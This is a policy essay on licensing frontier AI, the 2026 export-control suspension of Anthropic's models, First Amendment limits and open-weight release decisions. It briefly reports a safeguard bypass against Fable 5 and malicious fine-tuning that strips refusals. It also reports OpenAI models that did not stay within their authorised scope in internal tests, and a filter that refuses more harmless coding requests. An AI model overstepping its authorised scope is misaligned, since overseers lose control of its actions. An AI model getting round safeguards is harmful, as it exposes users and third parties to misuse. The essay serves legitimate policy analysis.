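Supporters of licensing often point to the FDA. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls the agency's method "approval regulation", which combines a required minimum of experiments with a licence that depends on their results. Because a company can't sell a drug without good experiments, it has an incentive to run them that voluntary testing doesn't provide.

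Carpenter and Ezell found that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI, for four reasons. One is that the regulated product is hard to define, because a developer can give a model new tools or fine-tune it after approval, while a drug's molecule stays the same. Another is that the harms are deeply uncertain. An FDA reviewer can count heart attacks in a trial with thousands of patients, but nobody can run a trial to measure how often a model leads to a pandemic.

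Harm from a model can also spread well beyond its user, while a drug's side effects mostly fall on the patient. One company may train a model, another fine-tune it and a third host it, so it is unclear who should hold the licence. These difficulties weaken the analogy with drugs but do not refute the case for a licence. The risk to third parties is a reason to control models more tightly than drugs, since patients can weigh a drug's risks for themselves. Carpenter and Ezell recommended learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests, which could make approval more workable later.

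After approving a drug, the FDA still collects reports of side effects and can require further studies or withdraw the drug. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, says testing before deployment is important but "not enough", and wants lawmakers to add reporting of adverse events. Without such reports, a licensing agency would judge new models without knowing how the ones it had already licensed performed after release.

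### Objections and replies

Critics say that an agency can't license models when nobody agrees on what makes one safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a model passes its audit if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an auditor might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small and unknown chance of a pandemic. Supporters can answer that the law could begin with a few narrow prohibitions. The Romney bill limited its evaluation to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and compared them with a baseline. This answer is fairly strong for cyberattacks, where testers can watch a model succeed, but much weaker for biology. The laboratory evidence there is still inconclusive, so licensing would mostly be a decision about who benefits from the uncertainty.

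Delay is a more concrete worry. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about three months apart, and a 60-day review of each would take up most of that time if it began only when the model was finished. Customers would wait for useful products, and defenders for tools that find flaws in their own software. Reviewers could shorten the wait by starting on earlier versions during training and letting selected defenders use the model meanwhile, but they would need many more staff than the US testing centre has. Requiring a strict licence while giving the agency only $10 million would in effect impose a moratorium without a vote on one.

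Licensing may also protect the companies that already lead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and several contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* worked at leading developers. If an application cost $5 million to prepare (an assumed figure), a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend 12.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) add in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that market concentration is a safety problem, because one flaw in a dominant model would affect every product built on it.

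Fee waivers for small firms, which the FDA offers, would reduce the cost but not the delay. Exempting small firms would allow a start-up to release a model that gives serious help with biological weapons. The high cost of training already limits the number of frontier developers, so a licence confined to the frontier would probably increase market concentration only slightly. The burden would be heavier for companies that adapt other people's models, and a law that required each of them to apply would significantly harm competition.

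The objection that licensing could be misused politically is harder to answer. An official who must approve every model can ask for changes that have nothing to do with safety, and a developer with a launch date will be tempted to agree. India issued its advisory after an AI model's answer about the prime minister, and China's rules openly require testing for political content. The US administration's treatment of its own testing centre adds to the concern.

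The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) draws the opposite lesson from recent American experience and wants legislation soon. The government has been using old powers that Congress never designed for frontier AI and that give the affected company no due process, as with the export controls on Anthropic's models in June. A statute that set out a short list of permitted grounds, required written reasons and gave companies access to a court would restrain officials more than the present arrangement does. That is a good argument for a statute, but it favours a stop power over a licence, because officials have to justify each use of a stop power but can put pressure on a licence applicant simply by not answering.

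A country's licensing law does not bind developers abroad. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that licensing can work only by keeping powerful models from spreading, and that this will fail as training gets cheaper and more people learn how to do it. They preferred to strengthen the defences that attackers have to get past whichever model they use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expanded this into a general case for resilience over restriction.

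A US licence could cover a foreign company that offers its model to American users, as the Romney bill would have done, but it could hardly stop an American from downloading weights from a foreign site. Gottheimer's companion bill would keep Chinese-developed open-weight models off federal devices, which would protect little beyond government offices. Supporters of licensing can reply that a delay is still useful. The open-weight model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models in cyber ability, so holding back an American model could give defenders some months to prepare, though the number of months is uncertain. The delay helps only if people use it to fix software, so licensing and resilience are less opposed than they appear in the debate.

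A licence required only for release also comes too late to prevent harm from a model still inside the company. It would not have covered the internal test behind the Hugging Face attack, and it would not protect a model's weights from theft in the months before the company applies. Lawmakers could extend the licence to training or internal use, which Anderljung and colleagues considered, but officials would then have to decide on a model whose abilities nobody had measured, and each experiment might need a permit.

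The rule for drug trials offers a middle course. A developer whose model crossed a stated capability threshold would notify the agency before using it widely inside the company, describe how it would contain the model, and proceed after 30 days unless the agency objected. The notice would have to cover testing, since a developer must run a model to learn that it is dangerous. The agency would also need an emergency power for accidents, and the FRONTIER Act's stop power at least covers internal use.

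## Blocking a release under existing law, and the limits set by free speech

Congress has not passed a law that lets the government stop an AI model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped two by using export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. It did so in a private letter to Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a model because officials had asked it to. If the government tried to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, it would also have to deal with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech.

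### From June 9 to July 9, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. US and British testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release. A person close to the company said the government had approved the launch, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

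On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere in the world, including people in the United States on temporary visas and Anthropic's own foreign staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

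Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and the company's. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

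Anthropic later gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, this technique added almost no risk. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and officials could reasonably have worried that a variation on the technique would bring out more of what Mythos 5 could do, though they published no evidence for that at the time.

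Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On June 23, a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, according to The Next Web (2026).

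On June 26, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, after about 19 days.

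By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also committed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable and future models". The last commitment covers much more than the flaw that started the dispute.

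OpenAI never received such a letter about GPT-5.6. It had been previewing the model for officials for about a month and had planned an open launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that, at the government's request, OpenAI gave the model to only about 20 partners on June 26, and the government had to approve each customer. CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions.

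Late on July 7, OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. But according to *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026), OpenAI itself had said it received a green light. Altman did not specify the changes he said OpenAI had made during the talks.

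### How the letter worked

Export controls usually rely on a public list, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names products and technologies and states which destinations require a licence. BIS can act much faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in private that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chip-making equipment from particular buyers in China.

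Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for that concern. But the letter also applied to civilians in countries the regulation does not name, such as Canada.

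Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review licence applications, according to S&P Global (2026), so blocking all exports of Fable 5 required fewer agencies than licensing one. House members had asked in their own letter whether this was lawful, because the section on emerging technologies has its own requirements for consultation and public notice.

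Kessler also said the government had assessed the risk independently, and pointed to CAISI as the body that does this work. That is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that CAISI's tests apparently had little effect on the decision. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

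A licence requirement for exports applies only to exports. These include sending an item abroad and "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. Whether giving a foreigner access to an AI model counts as an export depends on what the foreigner receives.

| Person | What they receive | For calling it an export | Against |
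|---|---|---|---|
| A user in Paris | Replies | Some replies may themselves contain controlled technology | The weights stay in the United States |
| A French student in Boston using the same app | Replies | Releasing technology to a foreign national counts as an export | The student never sees the technology behind the replies |
| A French engineer at the developer | The weights | The engineer has the technology itself | BIS had no enforced listing for weights in June 2026, so the case rests on the letter |
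| Anyone who downloads an open-weight model | The weights | A copy crosses the border | The rules exempt published material |

BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service that its rules do not cover. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, presumably because its members thought existing law did not do so.

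Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument based on the meaning of "release". BIS explained in 2016 that someone who could access a technology has not received it, because nobody has revealed it to them. A person who asks Fable 5 a question sees an answer, but not the weights or the source code.

Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible, and he distinguished three things it might be trying to control. The weights fit export law best, but controlling them would affect only staff with access to them, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Particular outputs might also count as "technology" if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as software for breaking into computers. A ban on all use of the model is the hardest to justify, and would make sense only as a precaution if the filters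 could not be trusted to stop the dangerous outputs.

The theory about outputs is clever, but Lutnick's letter did not use it. The letter required a licence for the two models it named, but did not specify which replies were dangerous or which controlled items those replies would help anyone build.

The government could also cite distillation, in which a foreign laboratory trains on a model's answers and can obtain much of the technology without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can work back from it to the source code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. But reverse engineering is slow, while distillation can work with very few examples, which weakens the comparison. Even so, the risk of distillation would justify limits on heavy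 or suspicious use more easily than a ban on every foreign user.

On the whole, Anthropic had the better legal case regarding ordinary users, and the government had the better one regarding foreign staff who held the weights, but no judge has ruled on either. Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a page from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. A future challenger could not simply argue that the department's decision was unreasonable, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for lawsuits against agencies. The challenger would have to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

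### Whether this was licensing in fact

In August, the Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together gave the president control over the standards for new models, who gets them early and when the public gets them. It conceded that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, but objected to the secrecy and lack of legal limits. It also warned that a president could favour one party or company when choosing the trusted partners.

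The administration can cite the June executive order, which disclaims any licensing requirement, and its own statement that OpenAI was free to launch when it liked. It gave a security reason for each step, and both restrictions ended within three weeks. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* interprets the government's actions more favourably, as a disputed safety intervention that used the wrong instrument because export control was the only one available.

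The security reason and the short duration don't answer the charge, because the Food and Drug Administration also has good reasons for making companies wait, and a licence granted in 13 days is still a licence. The relevant facts are whether the developer needed permission and what protected it from an unfair decision. An official or a developer's lawyer can establish them by asking three questions.

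| Question | Anthropic, from June 12 | OpenAI, from June 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Could the developer have refused? | No, not lawfully | Yes on paper, at the risk of receiving a letter of its own |
| On what published standard did officials decide? | None | None |
| Who could review the decision? | A court, on narrow grounds | Probably nobody, because there was no formal order to challenge |

The first question is the hardest to answer for OpenAI. The company called its cooperation voluntary, and Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been working with officials on the launch since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of a similar letter can't explain all of its cooperation. But by June 26 OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose its two best models overnight. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our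 disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

Officials also seem to have treated similar models differently. On June 22, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model with abilities close to those of Mythos, and met much less political resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). The comparison with a public model like Fable 5 is imperfect because OpenAI aimed GPT-5.5-Cyber at security companies and researchers. Still, the episode suggests that the government did not require approval for every powerful model, and that outsiders could not tell when it would.

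"Licensing in fact" therefore describes the GPT-5.6 launch fairly well, even though no legal order was involved. The public had to wait until officials were satisfied, and OpenAI behaved as though it needed their agreement. The phrase fits the June 12 letter less well. The letter required a licence, but Anthropic had already released the models, apparently with the government's approval, so the order worked as a recall. This may be worse for a developer than a licence, since passing the government's review did not assure Anthropic that it could keep the models on the market.

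Two cases are too few to establish a lasting system. If a developer declined a request to delay and launched without consequences, that would be good evidence against the think tank's claim. The claim will become hard to deny if officials keep deciding launch dates without publishing a standard. OpenAI accepted testing but disliked how the government used it. Altman wrote on X that he did not "like the idea of the government picking the customers".

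### The exemption for published material

The export rules that worked against a hosted model might fail against published weights. Section 734.7 of the export regulations exempts software and technology that the public can get and redistribute without restriction, for example from an open website. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have used this exemption because so many people had access to Fable 5. That argument seems weak, since users received the model's replies and Anthropic never allowed anyone to redistribute the model itself. Weights posted for anyone to download fit the exemption much better.

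The Biden administration kept to this principle in its AI diffusion rule of January 2025. The rule put the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations on the control list for the first time. It exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, because foreigners could already download something better. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) gives a practical reason for exempting published weights, which is that nobody can contain them.

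In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were to start, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as gone, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the Commerce Department had no working control on model weights when it wrote to Anthropic a year later.

The department wrote the exemption and can narrow it, as it already does for some encryption software. It might not need to, because the exemption covers material that a company has already made available to the public. Officials could write to a developer the day before a planned open-weight release and argue that the weights are still unpublished. The developer would then probably invoke the First Amendment.

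### Censorship before publication

American courts distinguish between punishing someone for what they have published and stopping them from publishing it. Stopping publication is called a prior restraint, and courts presume that it is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claim that publication would harm national security. The presumption can be overcome, and in 1979 a federal judge barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper had published similar information.

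A licensing system can be a prior restraint even if officials approve nearly everything. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved it, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the system lacked three safeguards:

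- The censor must go to court and prove that the film lacks constitutional protection. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it has it.
- Any ban before the court rules must be short and must only preserve the existing situation.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The June letter would have failed all of these safeguards if a court had applied them. Lutnick did not go to a judge, his order applied "until further notice", and no court had to rule by a deadline.

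Courts do not require all of this from every permit system. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) concerned permits for large events in city parks. The Supreme Court held that a permit system that does not depend on what people want to say needs only adequate standards for officials to follow and effective review by a court. What courts would require of a rule about model weights therefore depends largely on whether the rule targets what the weights communicate or what they do.

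### The encryption cases

Two disputes from the 1990s are the closest parallels to blocking the release of model weights. At the time, the US government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it, and it counted posting the software on the internet as export.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the text that programmers write and read. In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It found that the licence rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked the *Freedman* safeguards, but said it was not declaring all software to be speech. The court later withdrew the decision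 so that a larger panel could hear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein*, though well known, does not bind any court.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export the printed chapter containing the code but needed a licence for the electronic version. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. It added that code also makes computers carry out tasks, and that the government may regulate this function under a more lenient test. The government has to show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas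 and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the licence rules met this test.

### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein argued in a 2024 Lawfare essay, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, that the encryption cases do not extend to weights. Courts protected source code because people write it and read it to learn from one another. Nobody writes a model's billions of weights by hand or reads them to find out what the developer thinks, so they are more like the inside of a machine. His claim is only about a general right. A particular restriction could still violate the First Amendment, for instance if officials banned a model for its political answers.

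The best reply is that researchers learn from the weights themselves. They compare, alter and inspect them to find out how a model represents facts or why it refuses a request. Publishing weights with a paper gives other scientists a result that they could not get from the text alone, though they need software to study it, as they would with a genome. The Supreme Court has also moved towards protecting data. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it struck down a state law restricting the sale and use of pharmacy records, and said that creating and spreading information is speech. On this view, it does not matter that a computer produced the weights.

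This reply shows that publishing weights can be speech, at least among researchers, but the government might still win. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech and still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. A ban on publishing the weights of a model that can take over a company network looks similar. The government would need evidence that the model can do this and that a narrower measure would not be enough. The second would be hard to show if an equally capable model were already free to download.

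No court has decided whether publishing a model's weights is protected speech, which test would apply if it is, or whether *Freedman* would govern a licence for open-weight release. Courts have also not settled how far the First Amendment protects what a hosted model writes. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to hold that a chatbot's words were speech. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, had argued that AI output often deserves protection, partly because users have a right to receive information.

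If a court did apply *Freedman* to weights, Romney's 2024 bill would be the most vulnerable of the bills in Congress, because it keeps a refused developer's appeals inside the Commerce Department. The American AI Security Act limits the wait but does not require the government to go to court. The FRONTIER Act's exception for constitutional claims would let a developer that argued its weights were speech challenge a provisional order at once. Anthropic's draft, which leaves suspension to a judge, comes closest to what the Supreme Court required for films.

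## Deciding whether to withhold the weights

Even if a court let officials stop an open-weight release, they would still have to decide whether to stop a particular model's. Developers face the same decision whenever they consider publishing weights. A developer can correct a mistaken decision to withhold weights by publishing them later, but can't recall them once they are published. This is a reason for caution, but not for withholding every model, since many are too weak to do serious harm. The decision depends on five questions, only some of which can be answered with a capability test.

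| Question | What a capability test contributes | What else the decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have the dangerous ability? | A direct answer if the model succeeds, a weak one if it fails | Results from a version that someone has retrained for misuse |
| Does it add to what attackers already have? | A comparison, if testers give the same tasks to models anyone can download | Evidence of what attackers achieve with those models and with ordinary tools |
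| Would its safeguards survive in users' hands? | Nothing | A separate test in which someone tries to train the safeguards away |
| How soon will others match it? | A starting point | The record of past gaps, and what rivals plan to publish |
| What do people lose by waiting? | Nothing | Evidence from researchers, businesses and defenders, and a political judgement |

### Whether the weights add to the risk

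*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open weights by their marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* lists the method's six steps. The analyst specifies a threat, estimates how much of that risk exists without open models, and examines existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk that the weights would add, assesses how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

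The answers can differ between fraudulent emails and attacks on company networks. Criminals can write fraudulent emails without AI, and mail filters stop many of them regardless of who or what wrote them, so a model that writes good ones may add little. Far fewer criminals can take over a defended company network, so a model that lets many more of them do it adds a lot, and defenders would have to repair thousands of separate systems.

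In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found the research too weak to establish how much risk open models added for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because each covered only some of the steps in assessing that risk and used different assumptions.

The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, took a similar view that July. NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict the weights of the systems then available. It thought the evidence could not show either that restrictions were justified or that they would never be justified. It wanted the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to respond quickly to specific risks.

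Open models have become much more capable since then, and attackers use them. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at another firm, Dream, found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. These cases are evidence of misuse, but they don't show that the attackers would have failed with other tools.

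Monitoring is also hard to act on if it begins after the weights are published. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8. (The June order to stop publishing assessments apparently did not cover it.) The timing was better for Kimi K3, which another Chinese company, Moonshot, released on July 16. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as not yet published and due by July 27, but neither institute could have made a Chinese company wait.

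The result of a marginal-risk analysis depends on the baseline. A closed model of equal ability is a poor baseline, because its developer can filter requests and ban users. An attacker's closest substitute is the best model already free to download. But if officials compare each release only with the best open model at the time, small increases can add up. If a rule allows each release to raise attackers' success rate at some task by up to three percentage points over that model, ten releases could raise the rate from 5% to 35%. Officials can prevent this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do in a chosen year.

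### What an attacker could make of the weights

Refusal tests are a poor measure of how dangerous an open-weight model is, because users can train the refusals away. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's tasks, the testers tried again a few times. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting. Anyone deciding whether to release the weights should therefore consider how capable the model becomes after being trained to do harm.

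OpenAI tested this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and rewarded the model for succeeding at them while it could browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles in an environment where it could write and run code.

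The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the company's High threshold in both fields. It might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two. OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the tests of that model and agreed that it had not reached High, and the results contributed to the decision to release.

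This is much better evidence than an ordinary test, because it includes what a skilled attacker might do to the model. It still covers only two fields, and OpenAI was judging its own product. It also relies on the training methods of 2025, but attackers can keep the weights and use better methods later.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, suggests how much later training can add to a model's capabilities. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from post-training. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on part of the Chrome browser, Z.ai reported a score of 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 54.4 for GLM-5.3 about two months later. Z.ai has more skill and computing power than most attackers, but some states could probably match it. An official who relied on GLM-5.2's score in June would have underestimated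 how capable such a state could make the model by August.

A developer can also try to publish weights that never contained the dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training several models, with 6.9 billion weights each, on data from which documents about biological threats had been removed. The filter first searched for suspicious terms, then used a small model to judge the documents that contained them. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation and caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The paper then tested whether the filtered models could be taught the missing knowledge, using up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 2,500 books. They resisted this more than ten times better than models with existing protections added after training.

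The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Filtering might therefore do little to hinder an attacker who already has the right scientific papers. The models were also much smaller than the leading open models of 2026, which have hundreds of billions of weights, so the result may not hold for those.

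Filtering probably works less well for cyberattacks, because much of the relevant skill is ordinary programming. Z.ai calls GLM-5.3's cyber ability "emergent" in its model card and reports that it grew faster than expected during post-training. But Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws. If deliberate training produced most of the gain, other developers could leave that training out. Tencent and Moonshot have recently scaled back the offensive abilities of new models, according to Ding and Anderson. Lower scores on an ordinary test would not show that this protects anyone, so testers would also need to measure how easily a user could train the abilities back.

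### Four decisions

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a small version with 124 million because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published a replica in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

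OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-2 wrote fluent text, and readers in a survey found much of it credible. The company had to guess whether this would lead to widespread misuse. By November, it had seen no strong evidence of such misuse. The staged release gave researchers some time to study the model and build detectors, but the replica showed how soon a small team could build and release its own version of a withheld model.

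Anthropic had stronger evidence in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. The software flaws the model had found and its results in UK AISI's network test suggested that it would be dangerous without safeguards, but they did not show how much risk it added beyond that of models already public. Anthropic still had to judge which organisations should get access and how long their head start would last.

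OpenAI matched part of Mythos Preview's ability 16 days later, when it made GPT-5.5 available. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of UK AISI's attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In CAISI's tests, the two models scored about the same on hacking puzzles, but Mythos Preview scored much higher on ExploitBench, at 57.2 to 40.7. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 with safeguards and withheld the weights, so the restriction on Mythos Preview may still have slowed attackers. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic was still limiting access to Mythos Preview in November.

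In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters, it did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such tests can show that a model oversteps its instructions, but OpenAI had to judge how much overstepping to tolerate. UK AISI had found similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling. Developers can also retrain a model to correct such behaviour and test it again, and by December OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

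Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had planned to publish the weights in these two cases. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights, but delayed their release for two weeks because of the model's cyber ability. It used the time to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access. The test results supported Z.ai's warning. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was slightly higher than Anthropic's Fable 5. It scored far below Fable 5 on ExploitBench.

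Z.ai could not have determined by testing whether defenders needed two weeks or six months. The company claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high-risk or critical, and its partners could hardly have repaired many of these in two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose company sells access to closed models, responded to the release with a public warning. The website Hugging Face has since counted about 410,000 downloads of the weights in one month.

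### How soon others catch up

Withholding weights gains time only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. Open models were on average four months behind. But this method counts an open model as having caught up even if it only plausibly has. If the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's, the gap would be six months.

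Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be even larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best systems.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but on a longer simulated attack it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute considers the second comparison weaker because it is based on fewer simulations. The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results may slightly underestimate them.

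By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on its cyber index, which would make it about as capable as those of January or February, before Mythos Preview. ExploitBench suggests a smaller gap. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 about four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2 in CAISI's tests. Z.ai's scores were two or three points higher than CAISI's for the two models that both tested, so GLM-5.3 was probably still somewhat behind even on this benchmark.

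An official should therefore plan for a lag of four months, though it could be as long as seven. The same lag matters more when progress is fast. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

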